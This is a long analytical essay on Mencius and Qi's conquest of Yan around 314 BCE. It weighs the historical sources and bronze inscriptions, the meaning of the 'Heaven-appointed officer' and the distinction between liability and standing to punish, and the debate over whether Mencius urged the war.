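# Who may authorize a punitive expedition in Mencius: the Heaven-appointed officer and Qi's invasion of Yan

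## The war between Qi and Yan, and the terms needed to judge it

In about 314 BCE the state of Qi, in what is now Shandong in eastern China, conquered Yan, its neighbour to the north. Mencius (Meng Ke, roughly 380 to 300 BCE), the most famous Confucian teacher of his day, was then a high adviser to the king of Qi. People accused him of recommending the war, and he answered that Yan deserved to be attacked, but that only a "Heaven-appointed officer" (*tianli* 天吏) could rightly attack it.

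The answer separates liability, which is whether anyone at all may rightly strike the target, from standing, which is whether a particular agent may be the one to do it. Yan's rulers could be liable to punishment even if Qi had no standing to punish them. Readers of Mencius still disagree about what confers standing. Some look for a commission from a higher ruler, others for good government at home or for a welcome from the people the invader claims to rescue, and some conclude that hardly any real army could qualify.

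### The abdication and the invasion

The crisis began when King Zikuai of Yan (also known as King Kuai) gave up his throne to his chief minister, Zizhi. According to tradition, a courtier persuaded him that the offer would prove his humility. Abdication had precedents in legend. The ancient sage Yao had passed over his own son and yielded the throne to Shun, a man of humble birth, who in turn yielded it to Yu. Pines (2005), in *Subversion Unearthed*, treats Zikuai's act as an attempt to follow Yao and Shun, and examines three recently discovered manuscripts, probably from the later fourth century BCE, that favour abdication. In one, the way of the sage kings is to abdicate rather than hand the throne to their heirs. In another, Confucius explains that good men in antiquity passed the throne to one another, and that Shun had been ploughing wasteland when Yao found him. Zikuai was acting on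 an argument then in circulation, and the disaster that followed did much to discredit it.

The fullest account of that disaster comes from Sima Qian, who wrote his *Historical Records* around 100 BCE. He writes in his chapter on Yan that the state fell into disorder under Zizhi, and the crown prince, Ping, plotted with a general named Shi Bei to overthrow the minister. Qi's generals told their king that he would certainly break Yan if he attacked now. The king sent the prince a message that praised his plan to restore the proper relation of ruler and minister and put Qi at his disposal. The prince's party then besieged the palace but failed to take it. Shi Bei changed sides and died in the fighting, which went on for months and killed tens of thousands. Qi's army marched in only after this, and both Zikuai and Zizhi died.

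If Sima Qian's account is correct, Qi encouraged the revolt that gave it the opportunity to invade. But he wrote about two centuries later, and early Chinese historians freely composed speeches and messages, so the exchange with the prince is weak evidence of what Qi's king intended.

In the *Mencius*, the collection of Mencius's conversations, the king of Qi marvels that his state beat Yan within fifty days, though both were states of ten thousand chariots (the conventional measure of a great power). He thinks this was beyond human strength and fears that Heaven will send some disaster if he does not annex Yan. He annexed it, and the other states, alarmed that Qi had doubled in size, began planning to attack him and rescue Yan.

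The people of Yan rose against the occupation, Qi's army withdrew, and within about two years Yan had its own king again, King Zhao. He spent much of his reign preparing to take revenge on Qi. In Sima Qian's account, he told an adviser that Qi had taken advantage of Yan's disorder to attack it, and that he wanted able men to help him wipe out the former king's shame. In 284 BCE his general Yue Yi led the armies of Yan and several allied states into Qi and took some seventy walled cities, leaving Qi only two. Eno (2016), in an annotated translation of the *Mencius*, dates the attack to 285 and judges that Qi never fully recovered from it.

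### What the records and the bronzes establish

Almost every detail before the fifty days is uncertain. Sima Qian worked from conflicting state chronicles, and Archontology's *State of Yan*, a reference work on rulers, lists the different dates he gives. His chapter on Yan implies that Zikuai gave up power in 318, while his annual tables give 316. The chapter on Zhao also gives 316, though a misalignment in its calendar probably makes the true year 315. The chapter on Qin puts the abdication in 314, the date Pines also uses. Depending on the date, Zizhi held power for one to three years.

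The invasion is easier to date. The surviving text of the *Bamboo Annals*, a chronicle whose reliability scholars dispute, places it in 314, and most modern accounts use that date. In the *Annals*, Zizhi kills the crown prince, Qi intervenes because of the killing, and the invading army executes Zizhi for treason. This looks much more like a punishment than Sima Qian's version, in which Qi's generals see an opportunity and their king urges the prince on.

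The sources disagree about which king ruled Qi during the war. The king who discusses Yan in the *Mencius* is always Xuan, but in Sima Qian's chapter on Yan the king is Xuan's son, Min. Xuan is the better answer, because modern chronologies put his reign at 319 to 301 BCE, which covers every proposed date for the war, and because the followers who preserved Mencius's conversations had good reason to know which king he served.

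Three groups of inscribed bronzes supply evidence from people closer to the events. Penn Museum's *Ritual Vessel* describes the most direct, a square jar on display in Philadelphia. It is 37 centimetres high and still has traces of its malachite inlay. Twenty-nine characters engraved just above the base record that Chen Zhang captured the jar as booty in an attack on Yan. Chen Zhang is another name for Kuang Zhang, the general whom Qi sent against Yan. The museum dates the attack to 315, a year earlier than the usual date. The jar is physical proof of the looting of precious vessels for which Mencius reproached the king, though it settles nothing about the abdication.

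A second group comes from Zhongshan, a small state on Yan's border. In the late 1970s archaeologists excavated the tomb of its King Cuo, who died in about 313, and found three ritual vessels with long commemorative inscriptions. These revealed that Zhongshan had also invaded Yan, so Qi was not the only neighbour to profit from Yan's collapse. Wu, in *Material Culture, Power, and Identity in Ancient China*, dates Zhongshan's victory to 314 and connects it with a sudden change towards a more extravagant style in the king's bronzes. Wu also finds that the inscriptions emphasize the loyalty a chancellor owes his king, and that Cuo meant them to secure the throne for his heir. Cuo had reason to worry about both, since he had just watched Yan pass to its chief minister. The language of the inscriptions is strongly Confucian, but Wu compares it with events and concludes that Zhongshan's rulers did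 not faithfully follow the ideals they professed. Rulers were already using moral language for political ends, which is one reason for caution about any ruler of the period who described his war as a punishment.

The last bronze, in the Shanghai Museum, is evidence about who restored Yan. Sima Qian gave two accounts. In his annual tables, the crown prince dies in the same year as Zikuai and Zizhi, but two years later the people of Yan enthrone a Prince Ping. In his chapter on Zhao, Zhao chose the new king, a different prince named Zhi. The inscription on the bronze names a King Zhi of Yan and appears to refer to the campaign against Qi in his thirtieth year. If that is the campaign of 284, Zhi came to the throne in 314 and the Zhao account is correct. Archontology acknowledges that the reading of the inscription is open to dispute. This reading also fits poorly with Eno's statement that Qi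 installed a puppet who later broke free, since in the Zhao account a rival of Qi installed the new king.

### Heaven, its Son and the regional kings

Whether Qi had standing depends on what rank its king held, and by the fourth century BCE that question had no simple answer. After the Zhou conquered the Shang dynasty in about 1045 BCE, the new kings sent relatives and allies to govern distant regions as hereditary lords. Qi and Yan both began as outposts of this kind. Two bronze wine jars from a tomb near Beijing commemorate a royal order making a man named Ke Yan's first lord. A regional ruler therefore held his land, in principle, from the Zhou king.

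In 771 BCE raiders sacked the Zhou capital and killed the king. His successors moved east and soon controlled only a small territory around their new capital, though the line lasted until 256 BCE. In the seventh century BCE a few strong lords, whom historians call hegemons, assembled alliances and imposed some order while claiming to defend the king. During the Warring States period (453 to 221 BCE) the great states fought with mass infantry and absorbed weaker neighbours. Their rulers took the title of king (*wang* 王), which had belonged to the Zhou monarch alone, and even the ruler of the small state of Zhongshan acquired it. King Xuan of Qi and King Zikuai of Yan were thus equals both in the old order, as regional lords under the Zhou king, and by the titles they had given themselves.

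The Zhou king's title was Son of Heaven. Heaven (*tian* 天) is the moral power that gives and withdraws the right to rule, which is called the Mandate of Heaven. Heaven shows its will through events and the people's response, not through speech, so human beings have to interpret it and can do so to suit themselves.

Mencius also used "Heaven" for whatever lies outside human control. He told the duke of Teng, a small state under threat from Qi, that success was up to Heaven and that the duke's task was to do good. When a courtier talked the duke of Lu out of visiting him, Mencius attributed the missed meeting to Heaven too. King Xuan confused the two senses when he took his victory over Yan in fifty days as a sign that Heaven wanted him to keep the country. A strong army attacking a neighbour exhausted by civil war may win quickly without Heaven's endorsement.

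Hardly anyone expected the Zhou house to recover. Pines, in *Envisioning Eternal Empire*, finds that the thinkers of the age, despite their disagreements, shared the hope of a single monarch over "All under Heaven", meaning the whole civilised world. Mencius called the man who could achieve this by good government a true king, using *wang* in a moral sense that excluded the many rulers who merely held the title. The Son of Heaven of his own day had the rank to punish a state but lacked the power. The central question in the Yan case is whether the kings who did have the power, those of Qi and its rivals, could acquire the authority.

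### Tang, Wu and the two words for war

Mencius's models for a rightful war were two founders of dynasties. Tang overthrew Jie, the last ruler of the Xia, and established the Shang, probably in the sixteenth century BCE. King Wu of Zhou, whose father King Wen had built up the Zhou people's strength, overthrew the last Shang king, Zhòu. (The accent distinguishes the tyrant's name from the dynasty's; in Chinese they are different characters.) Wu's conquest is well established historically. The story of Jie is much less certain, and Eno thinks that storytellers modelled him on Zhòu. Mencius and his listeners nevertheless accepted both conquests as fact and believed that both tyrants had forfeited the Mandate.

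King Xuan saw a problem with these precedents, since Tang and Wu had been subjects of the men they overthrew. He asked Mencius whether a subject may kill his lord. Mencius replied that a man who ruins humanity and righteousness is a mere outcast, and that he had heard of the execution of the outcast Zhòu but not of the killing of a ruler. On this view, a tyrant loses his office through his own conduct, before anyone acts against him. This largely establishes the tyrant's liability, but it does not explain why Wu, of all the people Zhòu had wronged, was the right man to act.

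Two Chinese verbs mark the same distinction. *Fa* 伐 is the ordinary word for one state's military attack on another and implies nothing about who is in the right. It is the usual word in the *Mencius* for Qi's attack on Yan, and the word people use when they ask Mencius about it. *Zheng* 征 is narrower. In passage 7B.2 Mencius defines it as a superior's attack on an inferior, and adds that states of equal rank do not wage *zheng* on one another. Elsewhere he connects it with the related word *zheng* 正, "to correct". The usual translation, "punitive expedition", conveys both the difference in rank and the purpose of correcting a guilty ruler. Mencius does not always keep to his definition. In passage 1B.11 he uses *zheng* for King Xuan's campaign, while reminding the king that the people of Yan had greeted his troops as rescuers.

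Taken strictly, the definition rules out a punitive expedition by Qi against Yan, since neither king was the other's superior. It also seems to rule out the campaigns of Tang and Wu, who marched against their own superiors, although Mencius praised those campaigns as the best examples of *zheng*. Either "superior" means something other than political rank, or the Mandate had already passed to Tang and Wu when they set out.

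### The book and its author's post in Qi

The *Mencius* consists mostly of conversations and short sayings, and it contains no treatise on war that would settle the point. It has seven books, each in two halves, so "1B.10" means the tenth passage in the second half of Book 1. Mencius's followers assembled it, probably finishing after his death. Eno thinks the portrait of Mencius is based on the real man, partly because it is often unflattering, but he warns that the compilers put their teaching ahead of historical accuracy. They would also have known what harm the invasion of Yan eventually did to Qi.

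Eno reads Mencius's ethics as situational, a set of judgments fitted to particular rulers at particular moments. Many other scholars have looked for a consistent theory in the conversations. The choice between these readings affects the rest of this report, because a remark meant to restrain one king in one crisis may not be a general rule about war.

Mencius came to Qi as one of the advisers who travelled between courts, most of whom offered rulers expertise in strategy, diplomacy or farming. He wanted to find a king who would govern humanely enough to unite the world, and he had told a disciple that making the lord of Qi a true king would be as easy as turning over one's hand. Qi's capital housed many celebrated scholars at royal expense without giving them rank at court, but in about 315 King Xuan appointed Mencius a high adviser. This made his reputation useful to a king about to invade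 a neighbour, and Eno believes that Xuan lured him into appearing to approve the attack. Later writers said that Mencius had urged it. After the war Mencius resigned, went home to the small state of Zou and taught there for the rest of his life.

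## What Mencius said about attacking Yan, and whether he urged the war

Mencius's words about the war survive in three passages of the *Mencius*. Passage 2B.8 contains a private conversation before the invasion and a reply afterwards to someone who had heard that he was behind it. Passages 1B.10 and 1B.11 are audiences with King Xuan, one after the victory and one after the annexation. The Chinese Text Project has the Chinese text beside James Legge's nineteenth-century English translation, with 2B.8 in *Gong Sun Chou II* and both audiences in *Liang Hui Wang II*.

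### The private question in 2B.8

Shen Tong, a courtier of Qi, asked Mencius, in Legge's wording, "May Yan be smitten?" Mencius said yes, because Zikuai had no right to give Yan to another man and Zizhi had no right to accept it. He asked Shen Tong to imagine giving his own salary and rank to an officer he liked without telling the king, and the officer accepting them without the king's orders. Nobody would allow that, and Mencius saw no difference between that and what had happened in Yan.

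The charge here is only that two men treated a state as something one of them could give and the other could take. Mencius does not mention the civil war or any cruelty to the people of Yan. In 1B.11 he makes a different charge, that Yan's ruler was tyrannizing his people. A usurper who governed kindly would be guilty only of the illicit transfer. The salary comparison also assumes that Zikuai needed a superior's permission, as Shen Tong needed the king's, but Mencius does not name that superior.

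The compilers specify that Shen Tong asked privately. Legge has him ask "on his own impulse" and Eno "in private confidence", and Eno points out that the visit was unofficial. The Chinese word for "privately" here is *si* 私, which Mencius also uses for the private gift of salary and rank. Any defence of Mencius starts from the argument that if Shen Tong was not speaking for the king, Mencius was not advising the king.

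After Qi attacked Yan, someone asked Mencius whether he had urged it to. He said no. Shen Tong had asked him whether Yan might be attacked, he had said it might, and "they accordingly went and smote it". If Shen Tong had also asked who might attack Yan, Mencius said he would have answered, "He who is the minister of Heaven may smite it." (Legge's "minister of Heaven" is the Heaven-appointed officer.) He compared this with the case of a murderer. If asked whether the man might be put to death, he would say yes, and if asked next who might do it, he would name the chief judge (*shishi* 士師). But Qi's war, in Eno's translation, was "simply one Yan attacking another Yan", and Mencius asked why he would have urged that.

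Mencius denies only that he urged the war (the verb is *quan* 勸, to encourage or persuade), not that his answer contributed to it. Legge's "accordingly" translates *ran* 然, which here means taking something to be so, so the men of Qi accepted what Mencius had said and acted on it.

The condition about the Heaven-appointed officer also appears only in the second half of the passage, as something Mencius would have said. Nothing in the *Mencius* shows him mentioning it to anyone in Qi before the army marched.

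### Liability and standing in the case of the murderer

Translators render Shen Tong's question differently. In Eno's version he asks whether Yan "ought to be attacked", so a yes would recommend the attack. Legge uses "may", and a yes to that would at most permit it. The Chinese word is *ke* 可, which covers what is possible or acceptable and is weaker than "ought", so Eno's wording makes Mencius look guiltier of urging the war than the Chinese requires.

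The Chinese also marks a contrast that is hard to reproduce in English. When *ke* stands directly before a verb, the subject normally receives the action, so *Yan ke fa* 燕可伐 means roughly "Yan is attackable". With *keyi* 可以, the subject performs the action. Shen Tong's question uses *ke*. The follow-up question that Mencius says Shen Tong should have asked, "Who may attack it?", uses *keyi*, as does its answer. The lines about the murderer follow the same pattern, with *ke* for the man who may be killed and *keyi* for the judge who may kill him. The distinction between liability and standing is therefore in Mencius's own wording, not imposed by later readers.

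Yan's liability to attack does not settle whether Qi has standing to attack it. Liability means only that some possible agent could rightly attack Yan, and there may be no such agent at hand. If a country's only judge has died, for example, a murderer still deserves his sentence, but his neighbours may not carry it out.

Standing to punish does not make the target liable to punishment either, since a judge who executes an innocent man does wrong despite his office. In 1B.7 Mencius sets out a strict procedure for establishing that a man deserves death. He tells King Xuan to pay no attention when all his attendants or all his high officers say so. When all the people of the state say so, the king should look into the case, and he should have the man killed only if he finds for himself that the man deserves it. Mencius also uses the phrase for "deserves death" there, *ke sha* 可殺, for the murderer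 in 2B.8. The procedure concerns a single man within Qi, yet Mencius judged the rulers of a whole state in a few sentences, apparently without any such inquiry, though the facts of the abdication were public.

Chief judge was a real office, and the other passages that mention it show what Mencius's listeners would have had in mind. In 2B.5, Chi Wa gives up the governorship of a town and asks to be chief judge because the post will let him speak to the king. He resigns when the king ignores his advice. In 1B.6, Mencius asks King Xuan what he would do with a chief judge who could not control his officers, and the king says he would dismiss him. Mencius then asks what should happen if the whole state is badly governed, and the king looks around and changes the subject. So a judge's right to execute came with an office he could lose, and anyone in Qi could have found out who held it.

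The comparison with the judge explains why not just anyone may attack a guilty state, but it leaves open how a ruler could tell that he was entitled to. No procedure like the one that identifies a judge identified the Heaven-appointed officer, and a king who wanted Yan would be inclined to think that Heaven had chosen him.

The closing remark about one Yan attacking another has at least two possible meanings. The commentator Zhu Xi (1130 to 1200) took it to mean that Qi's government was as bad as Yan's. It may also mean that Qi repeated Yan's offence. Zizhi had taken the state without receiving it from anyone with the authority to give it, and King Xuan then took it with no better title. This second reading closely fits the case of the murderer, because a private avenger who kills a murderer adds a second unauthorised killing to the first.

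### After the victory: 1B.10

The fighting was over by the first audience, and the king wanted to know whether to annex Yan. He had received conflicting advice and took his quick victory as a sign from Heaven. Mencius, without discussing Heaven's intentions, told him to take Yan if its people would be pleased, as King Wu had taken Shang, and not to take it if they would be displeased, as King Wen had refrained from taking Shang.

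He then said that the people of Yan had met Qi's army with baskets of rice and vessels of congee because they hoped "to escape out of fire and water". If the water grew deeper and the fire fiercer under Qi, they would turn away again.

This last point qualifies the encouragement in the reference to King Wu. On Mencius's account, the people's welcome with food and drink showed only what they were fleeing. King Xuan might have taken it as proof that they were already pleased and that he could keep the country. But they could be glad that Qi's army had ended the civil war without wanting Qi's king as their own. He would have to keep earning their goodwill, which could disappear as soon as the occupiers behaved badly.

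Mencius did not mention a Heaven-appointed officer to the king, though this would have been a natural moment to do so. Readers still disagree about whether the test of the people's pleasure is compatible with 2B.8. The omission has an innocent explanation. King Xuan asked what to do with a country he already held, not whether he had been right to invade it, and an adviser who wanted to influence that decision had good reason to give him a test he could apply.

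### After the annexation: 1B.11

When King Xuan kept Yan, other states began planning to rescue it, and the king asked Mencius how to prepare for them. Mencius replied that he had never heard of a ruler with a territory a thousand *li* across (a *li* is about 400 metres) being afraid of others. He said Tang had started with only seventy *li* and won over the world. When Tang marched east, the peoples of the west complained that he had put them last. Where his army passed, the markets stayed open and the farmers went on working.

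Mencius then told the king that the people of Yan had expected rescue, but Qi's army had killed their fathers and elder brothers, bound their sons and younger brothers, torn down the ancestral temples and carried off the precious vessels. The other states already feared Qi's strength, he said, and had mobilized their armies because Qi had now doubled its territory without governing humanely.

Mencius thought there was still time to prevent the attack. He advised the king to order the release of the captives, old and young, and to leave the vessels where they were. Mencius also advised him to consult the people of Yan, set up a ruler for them, and then withdraw.

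Mencius wanted Qi to consult the people of Yan before installing a ruler, and to leave once it had done so. Yan's troubles had begun when Zikuai and Zizhi settled the succession between themselves, and Mencius's remedy included the people they had left out. King Xuan would still have helped choose Yan's next king, a considerable power for an invader who, by the standard of 2B.8, had no right to be there. Mencius does not say why he preferred this to an immediate withdrawal, but it was probably because Yan had only just come through a civil war.

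The two audiences give mixed evidence on the accusation that Mencius urged the war. In 1B.11 he speaks so bluntly to the king's face that it is hard to imagine he had promoted the war and wanted to keep his place at court. But every wrong he lists took place after the army had arrived. He does not say that the king should never have gone, and he describes the campaign in terms that would suit a rightful punishment if Qi had behaved better. The passage fits equally well whether he had disapproved from the start and saw no use in saying so now, or had hoped for something from the war and was appalled by how Qi conducted it.

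### The reports that he urged the king on

Two early works state outright that Mencius recommended the attack. In Sima Qian's chapter on Yan, after the prince's revolt has failed, Mencius tells the king of Qi that "this is the moment of Wen and Wu" and that he must not miss it. The king then sends his army. Yan's soldiers do not fight and nobody shuts the city gates. This agrees well with the *Mencius*, in which Qi conquers Yan in fifty days and crowds welcome its army.

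The *Zhanguo ce* 戰國策, or *Intrigues of the Warring States*, contains almost the same sentence in its first chapter on Yan. The book collects speeches and anecdotes, many of them about the clever advice of travelling persuaders. According to Chinese Notes' *Notes on Literary Chinese*, its original authors are unknown, and the scholar Liu Xiang (79 to 8 BCE) edited it into one work from fragments he found in the imperial library. Hamakawa (2023), in *中国古代儒家文献に見る反戦思想(8)*, a Japanese study of anti-war thought in early Confucian literature, also treats the book as Liu Xiang's compilation.

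These dates greatly weaken the case against Mencius. Sima Qian died before Liu Xiang could have edited anything, so he cannot have copied the sentence from the finished *Intrigues*. He must have used some of the same older material, so the two reports count as one. The names in that material also varied. The king is Xuan in the *Intrigues* but Min in Sima Qian, and the advice to attack comes from Chuzi alone in the *Intrigues* but from Qi's generals jointly in Sima Qian. If the same advice could be credited to different speakers, the words about Wen and Wu could have been credited to Mencius because he was the most famous person at Qi's court.

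They are also odd words for Mencius to have used. In 1B.10 King Wen is his example of a ruler who did *not* take a country, paired with King Wu to show King Xuan two possible courses. Someone who half remembered that conversation could easily have turned the two precedents into a single encouragement and moved it from after the war to before it. This is a guess, but it accounts for the two names and the mistake.

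Another possible origin of the belief that Mencius urged the war is less favourable to him. In 1B.3, an undated conversation, King Xuan confesses that he loves valour, and Mencius tells him to make his valour greater. King Wen, he says, stopped an invading army in one burst of anger and gave the people peace, and King Wu did the same when one man was behaving violently in the world. Mencius urges the king to do likewise, saying that the people are only afraid that he does not love valour. He thus invited King Xuan to imagine himself as Wen or Wu at the head of an army. A courtier who had heard that speech and then learned of the answer to Shen Tong might have concluded in good faith that Mencius favoured attacking Yan.

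Sima Qian gives a different impression of Mencius elsewhere. Chung Hwa Book's *孟子與政治* (*Mencius and Politics*) reprints his short biography of Mencius, in which King Xuan could not make use of him and the king of Liang thought his advice remote from practical affairs. Attack was admired at the time, and Qi's kings employed generals such as Tian Ji. Mencius kept talking about the virtue of Yao, Shun and the founders of the three dynasties, so he suited none of the courts he visited. This account fits poorly with the one in which he tells a king to seize his moment. Sima Qian seems to have used sources that disagreed without reconciling them, as he did with the dates that Archontology lists.

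We don't know whether Sima Qian had read Mencius's denial and disbelieved it, because we can't tell whether his copy of the book contained 2B.8. Goldin (2023), in *Mencius in the Han Dynasty*, notes that Sima Qian describes putting Mencius's book down with a sigh at the king of Liang's question about profit, so he had some written version. But Goldin also warns against assuming that the seven sections Sima Qian mentions were the same as the seven we have, which go back to an edition of the second century CE.

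The defence also has weaknesses. Eno thinks that in 2B.8 Mencius's followers took care to show that he had not approved the invasion. Their account establishes that the accusation was old, since someone puts it to Mencius himself. But if they had been free to invent, they could have had him say no to Shen Tong, or mention the Heaven-appointed officer straight away. Instead they recorded that he said a plain yes and qualified it too late, which suggests that the yes was too well known to leave out.

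The qualification is less secure. Yoshinaga (1998) argues in *墨家思想と孟子の放伐論* that Mencius formed his theory of deposing and attacking bad rulers as the Yan question developed, and that it began as a doctrine about rulers and subjects within individual states. If so, Mencius may have worked out his condition about who may attack only when the war forced him to, and then sincerely believed that he would have given it to anyone who asked. But the term "Heaven-appointed officer" also occurs in 2A.5, and Eno places the conversations of Book 2A in an earlier stay in Qi, so the idea was probably available to Mencius when Shen Tong came to see him.

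Mencius probably did not tell the king to attack Yan. The report that he did comes from a single anonymous source and conflicts with Sima Qian's own sketch of him. The king's embarrassment before Mencius when Yan rebelled also fits with his having ignored Mencius's warnings. But Mencius almost certainly told an official of Qi that Yan deserved to be attacked, since his own followers acknowledged it.

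### Wang Chong and Sima Guang against Mencius

The most searching critics accepted Mencius's account of the facts but still blamed him. Wang Chong, a sceptical writer born in 27 CE, devoted the chapter "Ci Meng" ("Criticisms of Mencius") of his *Lunheng* (*Balanced Discourses*) to Mencius's mistakes. Goldin finds that people in the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE) admired Mencius but thought him fallible, and that Wang Chong wrote about him in language that scholars of later dynasties would not have dared use.

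Wang Chong thought the accusation that Mencius had urged the war had some merit. He argued that Shen Tong asked his question because he already wanted to attack Yan. Mencius should have recognised this and told him at once that Yan might be attacked, but only by a Heaven-appointed officer, which would have ended Shen Tong's plan. Wang Chong also cited Mencius's claim in 2A.2 to "understand words", meaning that he can tell from what people say where their minds have gone wrong and what harm will follow in government. Wang Chong argued that someone with this ability should have understood why Shen Tong was asking.

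According to Goldin, Wang Chong makes a similar complaint elsewhere in the same essay, about Mencius's meeting with the king of Liang. The king asked about "profit", and Mencius rebuked him on the assumption that he meant wealth. Wang Chong objected that the word could also refer to security and good fortune, and that Mencius should have asked the king which he meant. In both cases, Wang Chong's criticism is that Mencius answered the words of a question without finding out what the questioner wanted.

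Mencius was capable of a better answer about invading Yan, a question that deserved at least as much care as he gave to gifts in 2B.3. There a disciple asks why he refused gold from the king of Qi when he had accepted presents from two other states. Mencius replies that the other presents had a purpose, one for travelling expenses and the other for arms to protect him. Qi's gift had none, and he says that giving a man money for no reason is buying him.

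Wang Chong's argument fails because he optimistically assumes that Shen Tong would have given up once he heard the condition. Shen Tong could as easily have reported that Qi's king was Heaven's officer.

In "Yi Meng" ("Doubts about Mencius"), the statesman and historian Sima Guang (1019 to 1086) criticized Mencius less for his original answer than for what he failed to do next. He allowed that Mencius could have kept out of the matter if the court of Qi had never consulted him. But Shen Tong had used Mencius's words to recommend the war, and Mencius knew there was more to say, since Qi did not govern humanely and had no right to attack. Sima Guang therefore thought Mencius was bound to tell the king this and stop him. He argued that a humane man could not sit and watch, because war decides whether people live and whether states survive.

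The *Mencius* contains much support for this. In 2B.14 Mencius explains that he decided to leave Qi after his first meeting with the king, but then the war began and it would not have been proper to ask permission to go. This explains why he was there during the war, and shows that he was in Qi and knew about the war when it started. His followers wanted to clear his name, and if he had protested to the king before the army crossed the border, they would surely have recorded it.

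By the time of the war, Mencius could not easily claim that protest was not his job. He had made a similar claim in 2B.5, after he prodded the chief judge Chi Wa into speaking up and Chi Wa lost his post as a result. People in Qi remarked that Mencius gave others fine advice but did not follow it himself. He answered that an official who cannot do his duty must resign, as must a man with a duty to advise when nobody listens, but that he had neither duty and could come and go as he pleased. In the next passage, however, he is a high minister of Qi on an official mission to Teng. He took no salary, as he says in 2B.14, but he still held office.

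He had also been severe with officials who said a matter was beyond their power. In 2B.4 he tells the governor of the town of Pinglu that thousands of his people have starved or fled in years of famine. The governor says he has no power over this. Mencius asks whether a man who takes charge of someone else's cattle and sheep, and can find no pasture for them, should return them to the owner or stand and watch them die. The governor admits he is at fault. In criticizing Mencius, Sima Guang holds him to the same standard.

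### The replies

Mencius's reputation had risen greatly by Sima Guang's time. As Goldin relates, Han Yu (768 to 824) had declared him the last of the ancient sages, and criticism of him now needed an answer. In the twelfth century Yu Yunwen wrote a book, *Zun Meng bian* (*In Defence of Honouring Mencius*), to rebut Sima Guang and other doubters.

In his commentary on the *Mencius*, which later became the standard one, Zhu Xi attributed Sima Qian's report to a garbled version of the story in 2B.8. He also quoted, with evident approval, a defence by an earlier scholar, Yang Shi. Yang argued that Yan deserved to be attacked, so Mencius was right to say so. If the king of Qi had punished Yan's rulers and comforted its people, nobody could have objected. Instead he killed and imprisoned the people, and they rebelled. Yang therefore thought it was a mistake to blame Mencius's words for the disaster.

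Yang Shi was right about the worst of the harm, since nothing Mencius said to Shen Tong recommended killing civilians or looting temples, and he condemned both as soon as the king consulted him. But the defence implies that Qi could have made its attack rightful by behaving well afterwards. In 2B.8, however, Mencius restricts the attack itself to a Heaven-appointed officer, just as only the judge may carry out an execution, even if someone else would do it humanely. The defence also does not address Sima Guang's objection. Even if Mencius's answer to Shen Tong was blameless when he gave it, he could still have been wrong to keep quiet once he saw how Qi was using it.

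### What Mencius owed Shen Tong and the king

The best defense of Mencius is that he gave a true answer to the question Shen Tong asked about Yan. An adviser cannot attach every possible condition to every statement, and if he had to foresee every use of his words, he would never give advice.

But his own example of the murderer shows why that is not enough. Suppose a crowd has caught the killer, and a man holding a rope asks a respected jurist whether murderers deserve to die. The jurist says yes and walks on. His answer is true and would be unobjectionable in a classroom, but the man plainly wants to know whether *he* may hang the killer, and the jurist knows that everyone within earshot will take the answer as permission.

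Mencius was in much the same position. An official of Qi was asking him about Yan, whose government had lost its legitimacy. Very few states could attack Yan, and Qi, its strong neighbour, was the most obvious of them. Mencius could have stated the missing condition in one sentence, as he eventually did. Wang Chong was right that an adviser ought to include the condition without waiting for the next question when misuse is this likely, the possible harm is this great and the precaution takes so little effort.

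The privacy of the conversation and the trap that Eno suspects the king of setting partly excuse Mencius's incomplete answer. But Mencius knew, as others did not, that people were misusing his words. Once he learned of the campaign, he was the one person in Qi who could say with authority that he had never endorsed it. His silence is therefore a more serious failing than the incomplete answer, unless he protested and his followers somehow neglected to mention it.

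King Xuan was still responsible for the invasion. Mencius had told him in 1B.7 that even the agreement of all his attendants and high officers was not sufficient reason to execute one man, so a remark passed on by a single courtier could not justify invading a country. Mencius also regained some credit in 1B.11, where he told the victorious king to his face what his army had done and how to undo it, though by then the people of Yan had already lost fathers and brothers.

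An earlier warning from Mencius would probably not have prevented the war. The opportunity was tempting, others at court were urging the king to take it, and he did not follow Mencius's advice about Yan even when he had asked for it. But a warning would have made it harder for Qi to invade with the apparent blessing of the best-known moral teacher of the day.

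## First view: only someone appointed from above may punish a state

Mencius said he would have told Shen Tong that only a Heaven-appointed officer might attack Yan. The simplest way to read this condition is to take "officer" literally, as someone who holds a post that somebody else gave him. On this view, a ruler needs an appointment from above before he may punish another state. A good case, a capable army or even an excellent character does not give him that standing, just as knowing the law well does not make a man a judge.

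### Superiors, equals and the wars of the *Annals*

In 7B.2, Mencius defines a punitive expedition (*zheng*) as a superior's attack on an inferior. The definition comes at the end of a very short passage on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a court chronicle covering 722 to 481 BCE. He finds no righteous wars in the chronicle, though he grants that some were better than others. Legge's translation, in Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin II*, ends "Hostile States do not correct one another", but "hostile" is misleading because the Chinese term, *diguo* 敵國, here means states of equal rank.

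Mencius thus dismisses more than two centuries of warfare in one sentence. If a war's righteousness depended on its cause or the army's conduct, he would have had to judge each war separately, since he concedes that they differed. Their common feature was that lords were attacking other lords. He may have thought that greed lay behind all of them, but because the definition immediately follows the verdict, it reads most naturally as the reason for it.

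Passage 6B.7, in the Chinese Text Project's *Gaozi II*, describes how the old order was supposed to work. The Son of Heaven toured the states and rewarded a ruler with land if the fields were well farmed, the old were cared for and able men held office. He reprimanded a ruler if he found weeds and grasping tax collectors. A lord who failed to attend the royal court lost rank the first time and territory the second, and after the third the royal armies removed him.

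Mencius sums up this system with two verbs. *Tao* 討 means to condemn a ruler and order his punishment, and *fa* here means to carry out the order. The Son of Heaven only *tao*, leaving the lords to *fa*. Qi could not condemn Yan's rulers itself, so under the old rules it could have properly attacked Yan only if the Son of Heaven had condemned them first.

The hegemons broke this rule by dragging some lords along to attack others, and Mencius calls them criminals against the founders of the three dynasties. Yet he lists with apparent approval the pledges that the most powerful hegemon, Duke Huan of Qi, had the lords make at Kuiqiu, and complains that the lords of his own day break all of them. The pledges included honouring worthy men, not restricting the sale of grain and not replacing an established heir. Duke Huan had sensible rules and the power to enforce them, but Mencius still denies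 that he could punish other lords on his own authority.

In 2B.8, Mencius compares Zikuai giving away Yan to Shen Tong giving away his official post, but he does not name Zikuai's superior. In the same hierarchy, that superior is the Son of Heaven. Mencius says in 7B.14 that a man becomes a great officer by winning over a lord, and a lord by winning over the Son of Heaven. Yan was therefore the Son of Heaven's to give, just as Shen Tong's post was the king's.

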